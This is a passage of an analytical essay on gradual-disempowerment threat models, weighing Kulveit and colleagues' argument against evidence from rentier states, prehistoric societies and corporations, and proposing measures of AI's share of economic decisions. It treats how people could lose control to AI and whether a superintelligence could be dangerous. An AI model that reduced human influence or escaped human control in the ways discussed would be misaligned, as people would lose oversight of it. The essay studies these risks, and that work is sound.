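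*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues share with other writers on gradual scenarios, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. Progress might be interrupted, because AI companies need investors, electricity and customers. Mass unemployment could reduce spending, or bring to power a government that restricts AI, before people had lost much of their influence. However, Christiano warned that a country that slowed down might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, which would discourage others from following.

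People can also lose control and still gain overall. Members of small prehistoric groups probably had more say in collective decisions than citizens of a modern state do, but most of us would rather live now. This comparison is a good reason not to treat every loss of control as a disaster, but it is weaker evidence about a future with AI, because modern states and companies developed while they depended on people's work.

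*Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens, offer a partial test. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that such governments become less responsive, but political scientists disagree about this. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for reliance on oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a fall in the government's dependence on taxpayers, though even oil-rich governments need officials and soldiers.

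### How far the comparison goes

Corporations have pursued narrow objectives for centuries without destroying humanity. That counts against any claim that a narrow objective is enough to cause catastrophe regardless of the optimiser's abilities and surroundings. But we can't use their record to estimate the risk from a system that is much faster than people, isn't made up of them and has no equal rivals. Arbital calls it a fallacy to assume that superintelligence must be harmless because it has a precedent. It also objects to calling corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

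The comparison is more informative about AI that companies already use, because the owners, customers and laws are the same. When German petrol stations let software set their prices, drivers paid more only where competing stations had all adopted it. Researchers could look for similar effects as AI takes over other decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output and the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI. If dependence on people is what restrains firms, those that automate the most should begin to treat outsiders worse than similar but less automated firms do under the same laws.
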